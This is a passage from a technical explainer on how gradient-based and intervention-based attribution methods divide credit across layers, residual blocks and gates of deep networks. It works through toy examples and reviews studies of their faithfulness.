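# How gradient-based explainers divide credit across the layers of deep networks, and how faithfully

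## What it means to credit a layer for a prediction

An attribution method, or explainer, scores how much each part of a neural network contributed to one output. These parts may be inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, or components inside the network. Engineers use the scores to work out why a model made a mistake, and researchers who study the inner workings of language models use them to choose which parts to examine more closely. Most explainers that need little compute use gradients, or something close to them, and work backward from the output layer by layer. The score of an early part is therefore calculated through more layers than the score of a late one, so the two may not be equally trustworthy.

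A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, which is a score for each class in an image classifier and a score, or logit, for each possible next token (a word or part of one) in a language model.

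Nearly all large models bend this chain. In a residual network, each block reads a running sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

s₁ = s₀ + B₁(s₀), s₂ = s₁ + B₂(s₁), and so on up to the last block.

The running sum is called the residual stream. The output receives the starting value plus everything the blocks added. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the blocks alternate between attention layers, whose heads move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers (MLPs), whose neurons process each position separately.

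The question of what mattered for a prediction can be about inputs, components or depth. Someone asking about inputs might want to know whether the model answered "Rome" because of the word "Colosseum". Someone asking about components, which are any internal parts that one can score or alter, might want to know whether head 3 or head 9 in a layer contributed more. Someone asking about depth wants to know whether the important computation happened in early or late layers. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes from an interpretability group, separates attribution to inputs from the search for the components that compute the output, but its table of methods has no separate row for depth.

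An explainer can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, if an explainer doubled every score in the first half of the network and got the rest right, it would still rank the heads within each layer correctly, but its comparison of layer 2 with layer 20 would be off by a factor of two.

When layers are connected only in sequence, all information passes through every layer, so deleting any whole layer destroys the output and each layer deserves all of the credit. Residual connections allow credit to differ between layers, because each block adds its output to a running sum, and the rest of that sum still gets through when one block outputs zero. Dividing the credit is hard, though, because later blocks use the outputs of earlier ones, so their effects overlap.

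*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to draw heatmaps over the pixels of an image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients (IG), also to score inputs. Researchers then turned to the network's internals and began studying language models by swapping activations between runs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a project, begun at the AI company Anthropic, that used gradients to estimate the effects of such swaps with little compute.

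### A two-layer network worked by hand

The differences between these scores are easiest to see on a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2)

For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the hidden units are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the output is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. The question is how to divide credit for that output.

The gradient ∂y/∂h₁ is the change in y per unit change in h₁, for a very small change. All three ReLUs are in their positive range, so the gradient is 1 for each hidden unit. For the inputs, the chain rule multiplies the gradients along each route to the output and adds the products. The gradient for x₁ is 1 through h₁ plus 2 through h₂, or 3. For x₂ it is 1 − 3 = −2.

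A slope measures sensitivity, though, and sensitivity is a different thing from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a forecast of future capital, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ is an investment of $100,000 and x₂ one of $1,000. The smaller investment has the steeper slope and is the right place for the next dollar. The larger one still accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000 total. Gradient×input allows for this by multiplying the slope by the value itself:

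xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ

In the small network, gradient×input credits h₁ with 3 and h₂ with 1, for a total of 4, which is twice the actual output. The total is too high because the output unit stays at zero until h₁ + h₂ exceeds 2, but gradient×input applies the slope above that threshold all the way from zero. The method can also assign too little credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient×input gives the function's only input no credit, even though the output is 1.

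Integrated gradients average the slope over the whole way up. One picks a baseline x′ to stand for the absence of a signal, such as a black image or a vector of zeros, moves from it to x in a straight line, and averages the gradient along the line:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a zero baseline, the small network's output is flat for the first half of the line and rises over the second, so the average slope is half the final slope. This gives 1.5 to h₁ and 0.5 to h₂, which add up to 2. The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) for any baseline, a property called completeness, but the individual scores depend on which baseline is used. A baseline also may not be as neutral as it looks. Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that an object detector still produces boxes and class scores for a completely black image.

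LRP starts from the output score and hands it down, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit put in. The quantity it hands down is relevance. Under the epsilon rule, the relevance that unit i takes over from unit j in the layer above is

R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight that connects it to j, and zⱼ is the sum of all such terms plus the unit's bias, the constant −2 in the example. The small number ε keeps the fraction from becoming too large when zⱼ is close to zero. With ε near 0, h₁ receives (3/2) · 2 = 3 and h₂ receives (1/2) · 2 = 1, exactly as under gradient×input. Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule and gradient×input agree whenever a network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

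The founding idea of LRP was conservation, meaning that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Here it rises from 2 to 4. In Bach and colleagues' formula, a bias absorbs or injects relevance, and the bias of −2 has injected the extra 2 units.

### Scoring by intervention

One can also skip the calculus, change something in the network and run it again. Leave-one-out sets a single input or component to zero, or to some other fixed value, and records the drop in the output:

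LOOᵢ = y(x) − y(x with xᵢ = 0)

Removing an item inside the network is usually called ablation. Setting h₁ to zero lowers y from 2 to 0, because h₂ alone cannot exceed the threshold. Setting h₂ to zero lowers y from 2 to 1. The two drops add up to 3.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | Inputs, total | h₁ | h₂ | Hidden layer, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Gradient×input | 6 | −2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
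| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| LRP, ε near 0 | 6 | −2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Ancona and colleagues note that leave-one-out uses an average slope, taken as one input moves from its baseline to its actual value while the others stay fixed. Integrated gradients use the average slope as all the inputs move together, and gradient×input uses the slope at their actual values. In a linear network without biases, all three methods give the same number.

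Zero is an odd value for many activations to take, and deleting an activation removes everything it carried, relevant or not. Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with a pair of prompts. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one chosen component with its saved value, let the later layers recompute, and see how far the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved. Everything that the two prompts share stays as it was, so the experiment isolates the part of the model that deals with the landmark. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of component n as

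I(n) = L(M(x) with n ← n(x′)) − L(M(x))

where M is the model, L is the quantity of interest (a difference of two logits, say), x is the original prompt and x′ the contrasting one. This is a total effect, since it includes whatever the later layers do in response. The direct effect is only what the component adds straight to the output.

In the small network, the contrasting input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.5 gives hidden units of 0.5 and 0 and an output of 0. Patching its h₁ into the original run changes y by −2, and patching its h₂ changes y by −1. In the reverse direction, patching the original h₁ = 3 into the contrasting run raises y by 1, but patching in h₂ = 1 has no effect because it cannot clear the threshold alone. Patching h₂ therefore changes the output in only one direction. Heimersheim and Nanda stress this asymmetry. Patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether a component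 is necessary, and patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The effects also don't add up. The separate changes to the original run sum to −3, but patching both units together changes the output by only −2. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out which interactions between components are undetectable when one patches a single site at a time.

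The drawback is cost, because every patch needs its own run. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one gradient:

Î(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n, with the gradient taken on the original run

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. In the example, the estimates for the original run are −2.5 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, while the true effects are −2 and −1. In the reverse direction, both estimates are zero because the contrasting run is on the flat side of the threshold, so the method misses the real effect of h₁.

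### Faithfulness, and what to compare the scores with

Faithfulness is how well an explainer's scores match the effects of interventions on the model. The simplest way to measure it is to ablate each scored item in turn and correlate the effects with the scores. Pearson correlation is high when the scores match the sizes of the effects up to a constant factor, while rank correlation depends only on their order.

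Other measures work on groups of items. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output from removing the top-scored items, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those items. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count in the explainer's favour. If an explainer ranks h₁ first in the small network, its comprehensiveness is 2 and its sufficiency is 1. A deletion curve plots the output as items are removed step by step, highest score first. An insertion curve starts with no items and plots the output as they are put back in the same order.

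These tests can disagree about which explainer is better. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time from an image of a handwritten zero. Following the leave-one-out ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients ranking changed it more. They then removed a hundred random subsets of n features and correlated each change in output with the sum of the scores in the subset. Leave-one-out is exact for n = 1 by construction, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. They also proved that none of the methods in the table above that assign contributions can match the effects for every n unless the network behaves linearly. A test that uses leave-one-out as its reference is therefore biased toward explainers that resemble leave-one-out.

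A trained network has no known set of correct credit scores against which to check an explainer. This is partly because nobody specified what each unit should do, but even complete knowledge of the function would not determine the right scores. For example, take min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), so that the output is 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives half to each. Leave-one-out gives a full unit to each, since removing either input brings the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who compare the first two methods on this function, call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every such method rests on assumptions about what counts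 as importance. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Setting h₁ to zero makes y fall to 0. Each intervention has a definite result like this, which is why Bau Lab's notes label ablation "ground truth". That label is too strong, and the same row of their table warns of unnatural inputs. When blanking out part of an image lowers a score, the cause may be that the network was never trained on such images. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate problems caused by the perturbation, the model and the explainer. Ablation is still the most common yardstick because there is no better one.

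Cui and Fan prefer to judge an explainer by how far the sum of its scores is from the intended total. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the credit is divided well. An explainer that gave all 2 units to h₂ would pass it perfectly. Bach and colleagues likewise noted in 2015 that conservation by itself does not guarantee a unique or meaningful answer.

### Why depth might matter

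To score a component in layer 3 of a 30-layer network, a backward method has to pass through the 27 layers above it, compared with only one for a component in layer 29. If each layer introduces a small error, and the errors all push in the same direction, the earliest layers should have the least accurate scores.

The bias can raise the total relevance while the stabiliser lowers it. With a large stabiliser, ε = 0.5, the epsilon rule gives the same small network a total relevance of 2 at the output, 3.2 at the hidden layer and about 2.59 at the inputs. The bias added relevance at the first step and the stabiliser removed some at both steps, so the total at the inputs is closer to the correct value than the total at the hidden layer, even though the inputs are further from the output.

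The structure of residual networks also gives reason to doubt that error builds up steadily across layers. Much of the route from an early block to the output is plain addition, which a gradient passes through without error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) makes this argument and then measures where the errors of attribution patching come from. The main source was curvature downstream of the patched component, and the component's own nonlinearity was a poor guide to the error. The layers above a component therefore matter, but their number may be a poor measure of their effect. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, the paper's warning signal for unreliable estimates was concentrated in layers 11 to 15, among the heads that carry out the tested task. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found the error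 even more localised in GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of it.

The accuracy of attribution patching also depends on the size of the change, because a linear estimate works best for small changes. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the method worked poorly for the whole residual stream, which is a large swap, and for the first feed-forward layer. It worked well for the other layer outputs and for individual heads.

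Direct comparisons across depth also fit the build-up story poorly. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers on two algorithmic tasks and found that gradient scores overvalued early components and undervalued late ones. The scores' rank correlation with causal importance was 0.72 for reversing a sequence and only 0.27 for sorting one. Ye attributes the errors to redundancy among the early components, which a gradient cannot detect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies models that control robots. In one of these models, for most kinds of altered instruction, attribution patching matched activation patching reasonably well in the early layers but increasingly underestimated effects in the later ones. This trend deserves caution because the overall agreement between the two methods was very weak. Still, both studies find that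 late components, which have the fewest layers above them, receive too little credit.

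## How credit is divided between layers joined by residual connections

When an explainer satisfies completeness, its scores add up to the same total in every layer through which all the information passes, whatever the network computes there. Comparing these totals therefore cannot show which depth mattered.

### Why full layers have equal totals

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients from inputs to hidden units. Their score, conductance, is the part of the inputs' credit that flows through a given unit. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give a tidy derivation. Cut the network F at a hidden layer, so that F(x) = G(H(x)). H computes the hidden units h₁, h₂ and so on from the input, and G computes the output from them. As before, the input moves in a straight line from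 the baseline x′ to x while α goes from 0 to 1. The credit that input i earns through unit j is

C(i,j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

Summing this over all inputs gives the conductance of unit j. Summing it over all units instead gives the integrated gradients score of input i, because the products ∂G/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ sum to ∂F/∂xᵢ by the chain rule. The total over all inputs and units is the same in either order, and by completeness it equals F(x) − F(x′). This holds wherever the network is cut, so the conductances in layer 2 have the same sum as those in layer 20.

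The two-layer network from the previous section makes a small ledger. For the input (2, 1) and a zero baseline, its output of 2 divides like this:

| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Input's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Unit's total (conductance) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

LRP has the same feature wherever conservation holds. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) added up the relevance at three depths of ResNet50, an image classifier with residual connections. For each of 100 images, all three sums matched the predicted probability. This confirms that their arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how much the layers at each depth contribute, because the sums would also match in a network whose early layers merely copied their input.

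Layers can still differ in how they spread the total credit over their units. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that 5 to 10 of the 5,484 filters in the Inception image classifier accounted for a typical prediction. (A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at every position in the image.) On average, they had to ablate 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance to change the predicted class. Lundstrom and colleagues pruned units in two layers of ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet50, in order of conductance. Removing the top-ranked units first quickly destroyed accuracy in an early convolutional layer, but the order made little difference in the second-to-last layer. They attributed this to importance being spread evenly across the later layer. A user who looked only at the strongest units would think the early layer mattered more, although both layers carry the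 same total credit.

### Three versions of integrated gradients for internal units

The definition of conductance calls for the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input, which is expensive. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. Summed over the inputs, the terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ are just the rate at which hⱼ changes as α grows. Conductance therefore simplifies to

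Cond(hⱼ) = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ · dhⱼ/dα dα

The credit for a hidden unit hⱼ is a sum over small steps that move the input from the baseline to its actual value. Each step contributes the gradient of the output with respect to hⱼ, multiplied by the change in hⱼ. This is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, except that the hidden units follow a curve instead of a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues note that a unit's value may even rise and then fall along the way.

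Researchers who study language models mostly use other versions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the differences in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and note that recent benchmarks omit conductance. Like conductance, IG-inputs varies the input, but it averages the gradient first and then multiplies by the unit's overall change, hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′). IG-activations keeps the input at x, replaces the unit's activation with values between hⱼ(x′) and hⱼ(x), and averages the gradient over those values.

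A function with a single input shows how much these can differ. Let h₁ = x, h₂ = x² and y = h₁ · h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, y also rises from 0 to 1.

| Version | h₁ | h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG-activations, both units together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The activation of h₂ changes mostly late in the path, when h₁ is already large and each further change in h₂ has a bigger effect on the output. Conductance accounts for this timing, but IG-inputs weights every stage of the path equally, so it gives h₂ too little credit and the total falls short of 1. Arora and colleagues consider IG-inputs a reasonable approximation when a unit's activation changes at a fairly constant rate.

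IG-activations instead averages the slope over one unit's whole range and multiplies it by the length of the range, which gives the exact change in output from moving that unit alone. With enough steps, a single unit's score is therefore the effect of patching in its baseline value. These effects overlap, so the total is 2. If both units move together, the total returns to 1, but they move along a straight line that the network never follows when its input changes. Sarpong and Commey explain that the endpoints of a path determine the total, while the individual shares depend on the route.

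Two papers may therefore report different quantities for a layer under the name "integrated gradients". The choice also affects comparisons between layers at different depths. When units are moved one at a time, a difference between layer totals may simply reflect more overlap among one layer's units than another's.

No version is best in every experiment. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores in Inception with the effect of ablating filters one by one. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient×activation (gradient×input applied to a hidden unit) and 0.79 for conductance. They had warned that single ablations would favour gradient×activation, since removing one filter is much like taking a coarse gradient. They also trained small classifiers on the filters that each score ranked highest. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient×activation. With twenty,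 it averaged 88% and 84%.

In a classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues ablated a tenth of a layer's neurons at once. In both layers they tested, conductance predicted the effect no better than a single gradient multiplied by each neuron's change from its baseline. Completeness guarantees that conductance will match the effect only when every neuron in the layer is reset to its baseline value, and this experiment left nine tenths of them unchanged.

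### Two blocks in a residual stream

In a residual network, all information passes through the residual stream, so the stream has the same total credit at every depth. Credit can differ only between individual blocks, and their effects overlap because later blocks build on earlier ones.

The smallest example has two blocks, each of which multiplies what it reads by a constant and adds the result to the stream:

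x₁ = x₀ + a·x₀, x₂ = x₁ + b·x₁

With x₀ = 1, a = 1 and b = 2, block 1 adds 1 and makes the stream 2. Block 2 then adds 4, making the output 6. The direct contributions, counting the starting value, are 1, 1 and 4, which add up to the output.

Ablation gives a different result. Without block 1, the stream is still 1 when it reaches block 2, which adds only 2, so the output is 3, a drop of 3. Without block 2, the output is 2, a drop of 4. Without either block, the output is 1, a drop of 5. The separate drops add up to 7, which is 2 more than the drop from removing both blocks.

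Multiplying out the two equations shows where the extra 2 comes from:

x₂ = (1 + a)(1 + b)·x₀ = x₀ + a·x₀ + b·x₀ + ab·x₀ = 1 + 1 + 2 + 2

Each term is a path from input to output. One path skips both blocks, one goes through block 1 only, one through block 2 only, and one through both. The last path, ab, is the interaction between the blocks. Removing either block removes this path, so both ablations count it. It is the only term whose credit is disputed between the blocks.

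Direct contributions credit the interaction to block 2, because block 2 writes it to the stream. Adding the blocks in the opposite order, with block 2 first, would credit it to block 1. Shapley sharing averages over both orders. Block 1 adds 1 when it comes first and 3 when it comes last, so its credit is 2. Block 2 adds 2 when it comes first and 4 when it comes last, so its credit is 3.

| Way of scoring | Block 1 | Block 2 | Sum |
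|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Block 2 added first | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley sharing | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Separate ablation (total effect) | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Even the order of importance changes between the rows. The network doesn't determine which row is right, because each row measures something different. The total effect is what the model would lose without the block. The Shapley value divides the blocks' joint effect fairly, if fairness means splitting the interaction equally. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of compute, because 30 blocks have more than a billion on-off combinations.

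Applying gradient×input to what each block adds to the residual stream gives the same scores as the ablation row. The output changes by 3 for each unit that block 1 adds and by 1 for each unit that block 2 adds, so the scores are 1 · 3 = 3 and 4 · 1 = 4. They match exactly because everything downstream is linear. A gradient method can therefore be perfectly accurate about each block and still produce scores that should not be summed across layers.

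### Many blocks, many paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed reading residual networks as collections of paths. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, because each path either enters or skips each block. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) points out that deleting one block removes only half of these paths, which helps explain why a residual network can survive the loss of a whole layer. The total effects of different blocks also overlap widely, since any two blocks share a quarter of all paths.

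Most paths through a residual network contribute very little to the gradient. Veit and colleagues found that in a 110-layer network, most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

Suppose that 30 residual blocks each add a tenth of their input to that input, and that the first block receives 1. The output is 1.1³⁰, or about 17.4. Paths from input to output pass through 15 blocks on average, but those that pass through four or fewer supply 87% of the output. Removing any one block lowers the output by 1.59, which is that block's total effect. The direct contributions, meaning the amounts the blocks themselves add, rise from 0.1 for the first block to 1.59 for the last. They therefore make the last block look about sixteen times as important as the first, even though the blocks are interchangeable. Total effects correctly rate the blocks equally, but they sum to 47.6, nearly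 three times the 16.4 that the blocks together added.

The path picture is exact only for linear blocks like these. If a block contains a nonlinear function, its output for a sum of inputs is no longer the sum of its outputs for each input, so the network doesn't automatically split into separate paths. *On residual network depth* (2025) reviews later work that gives the idea a firmer mathematical basis, including a framework called Jet Expansions, which also writes the computation as a sum over paths.

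### Direct and total effects in trained language models

Direct logit attribution is the standard way to measure direct contributions in a language model. It multiplies what an attention head or an MLP wrote to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, the last weight matrix, which turns the stream into logits. This skips all the layers in between. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) say in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that this makes early layers hard to interpret, because most of their effect on the output passes through later layers.

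Transformers have another cause of the undercount that the two-block example lacks. The model predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last token position, and anything a component writes at an earlier position can get there only through a later attention layer. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an early MLP might retrieve facts about the Colosseum at that word's position. That output's direct contribution to the logit for "Rome" would be zero, even if the answer depended on it entirely.

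Jantsch and colleagues recover the indirect part by working backward from the unembedding vector of the target word. At each block, they add to this vector a linearised version of what the block would do with its input. In the two-block example, the multiplier starts at 1 and becomes 1 + b = 3 below block 2, which is block 1's total effect. In a real transformer, the result depends on how one linearises attention and gates.

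An early layer with a low direct score does not always have a larger total effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, on prompts that ask for facts. They ablated each layer by replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts. They had expected total effects in early layers to be larger, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt the layers that rely on it. Instead, the direct effect was larger than the total effect in most layers and for most prompts, and the two were poorly correlated outside the late layers.

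The two-block example shows the same pattern when b is negative. The total effect of block 1 is a(1 + b), which is the sum of its direct effect a and the interaction ab. If a is 1 and b is −0.9, block 2 cancels most of its input. Block 1 still contributes 1 directly, but removing it changes the output by only 0.1. McGrath and colleagues observed late MLPs that counteract earlier layers in this way, and also attention layers that take over when an earlier one is ablated. The second behaviour, called self-repair, complicates the use of ablation as a yardstick and is discussed in a later section.

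*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) traced a case of cancellation in a four-layer language model. Six of the eight attention heads in the third layer together wrote a vector that erased about 91% of the output of one head in the first layer. To test whether these six heads were responding to the early head, the researchers hid its output from them but left it in the residual stream. After the third layer's attention, 91% of the output then remained, compared with 12% in a normal run.

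Direct logit attribution nevertheless gave the early head a substantial score. On a prompt about a cupboard that ends in "on the top or on the", the head seemed to favour the word "bottom". Janiak and colleagues then fed the head unrelated text 300 times, and the score did not change, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. This is only one head in one small model, but it is enough to show that direct scores can be too high or too low, because they leave out later layers, which may amplify or erase a component's output.

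### Splitting relevance at an addition

LRP has to decide at every skip connection how much relevance goes to the block and how much continues along the stream. The usual rule treats the addition like any other layer and splits in proportion. If the skip connection carries s, the block adds m and the sum has relevance R, then

R(skip) = s/(s + m) · R, R(block) = m/(s + m) · R

The block passes its share of the relevance down to its input. The total relevance at that input is the sum of what arrives through the block and through the skip connection. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes this sum for image classifiers.

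In the two-block example, the output's relevance of 6 splits into 4 for block 2 and 2 for its skip connection. These add back to 6 below block 2, then split into 3 for block 1 and 3 for its skip connection. Block 1's score of 3 and block 2's score of 4 equal their total effects. Relevance is conserved at each depth, but the blocks' scores overlap because 2 of block 1's 3 units came through block 2 and are counted in both scores.

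Proportional splitting inflates relevance scores when the two parts have opposite signs. Suppose the skip connection carries 10, the block adds −9, and their sum of 1 has a relevance of 1. The skip connection then receives a relevance of 10 and the block −9. These scores still total 1, but their absolute values add up to 19. Closer to the input, the positive and negative relevance can land on different units or pixels, where they no longer cancel. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, show that the size of the scores has no upper limit. If the parts are eᵃ and 1 − eᵃ, they always add up to 1, but the scores grow exponentially with a.

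Large opposite scores can be accurate. In this example, deleting the block would raise the sum from 1 to 10, so −9 correctly measures the block's effect on the sum. The score becomes misleading when later layers respond nonlinearly, because the output might hardly change even when the sum changes a lot. Large opposite scores also make heatmaps noisy, which was the practical complaint behind most of the alternatives.

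| Rule | Skip connection (10) | Block (−9) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10 | −9 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything to the block | 0 | 1 |

Chefer and colleagues first split in proportion and then rescale, so that each side's total reflects its absolute size. Otsuki and colleagues apply absolute sizes directly, separately for each unit:

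R(skip) = |s| / (|s| + |m|) · R, R(block) = |m| / (|s| + |m|) · R

The two methods agree for a single number. Both keep the scores small and the total unchanged, but they lose the sign of each contribution, so a block that lowered the sum by 9 gets credit for almost half of it.

Splitting credit equally between the block and the skip connection gives every block the same credit. The total credit in the stream is the same at every layer, so each block receives exactly half of it, even a block that adds nothing to the stream. The rule also gives all 2ⁿ paths through n blocks the same weight, whatever they carry. Sending all the credit to the block instead treats the network as a plain chain in which each block deserves full credit. Neither rule can show which block mattered more, although either may still produce a usable heatmap over the input.

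Otsuki and colleagues tested the rules on ResNet50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored each rule by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. Splitting relevance by absolute size scored 0.545, and splitting it equally scored 0.517. When they sent all relevance through the block wherever the skip connection was a plain copy, the score was 0.510 under either rule. Ordinary LRP scored 0.011.

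The splitting rule explains little of the method's large improvement over ordinary LRP. The method also rounds the finished heatmap to eight levels, to keep it from concentrating on irrelevant regions. Without rounding, the score of the best version fell from 0.510 to 0.376, close to the 0.371 that Grad-CAM, an older method that uses only the last convolutional layer, scored on the same test. Rounding therefore added 0.134 to the score, while splitting credit by absolute size instead of into equal halves added 0.028. Because the test concerned pixels, it also doesn't show whether the rule divides credit correctly between early and late blocks.

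Later work has not settled on one rule. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, avoid small denominators by dividing by the number of incoming connections instead of their sum. At skip connections, however, they normalise the two contributions before adding them, and a small divisor can still occur. Their scores satisfy conservation only up to a constant factor, so they are suitable for ranking pixels but not for comparing amounts across layers. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which explains forecasts of how long equipment will last, still splits credit into equal halves. It calls this the LRP-0 rule, although LRP-0 (the epsilon rule without its stabiliser) splits credit in proportion to each contribution.

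Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *REACH*, rejected the epsilon rule for a network that estimates the state of radio channels between vehicles. They argue that when the skip connection and the block nearly cancel, the stabiliser ε dominates the denominator. With a sum of 0.01 and an ε of 0.1, for example, only an eleventh of the relevance is passed on. They use gradient×input instead, which involves no division at an addition and which, as they note, equals LRP-0 in ReLU networks. This removes the stabiliser's distortion, but the two parts can still receive large scores that nearly cancel. With a downstream gradient of 1, parts of 10 and −9 receive scores of 10 and −9.

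Ngorima and colleagues also found that a filter's relevance depends heavily on where in a residual network it is measured. They scored each filter twice, once at the output of the block's convolutions and once in the residual stream after the addition. At the convolutions, the six types of radio channel fell into two families, with clearly different filters important for each, and the correlation between families was 0.65. In the stream, the scores for all six types were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.99. Using relevance to decide which filters to keep in a smaller network worked no better than choosing at random. They suspect that filters that add to the same stream are largely interchangeable, so a retrained network can work with almost any of them.

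## What gradients do at a multiplicative gate

Gradient×input passes the total score down unchanged when a network adds two computed values, but the total can double when the network multiplies two values that both depend on the same input. Most current language models contain such a multiplication in every layer, usually as a gate, which is a computed value that scales another computed value (the signal) up or down. Gradient×input can also give a gate too little credit, because a nearly closed gate has almost no gradient, however much of the signal it blocks.

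### Gated layers and their equations

The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give these equations for step t:

| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Cell input | zₜ = g(W_z·xₜ + U_z·yₜ₋₁ + b_z) |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i·xₜ + U_i·yₜ₋₁ + b_i) |
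| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f·xₜ + U_f·yₜ₋₁ + b_f) |
| Memory | cₜ = iₜ ⊙ zₜ + fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o·xₜ + U_o·yₜ₋₁ + b_o) |
| Output | yₜ = oₜ ⊙ h(cₜ) |

The W and U terms are learned weights, the b terms are learned biases, g and h are usually the S-shaped function tanh, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The input gate sets how much new information enters the memory, the forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate sets how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network.

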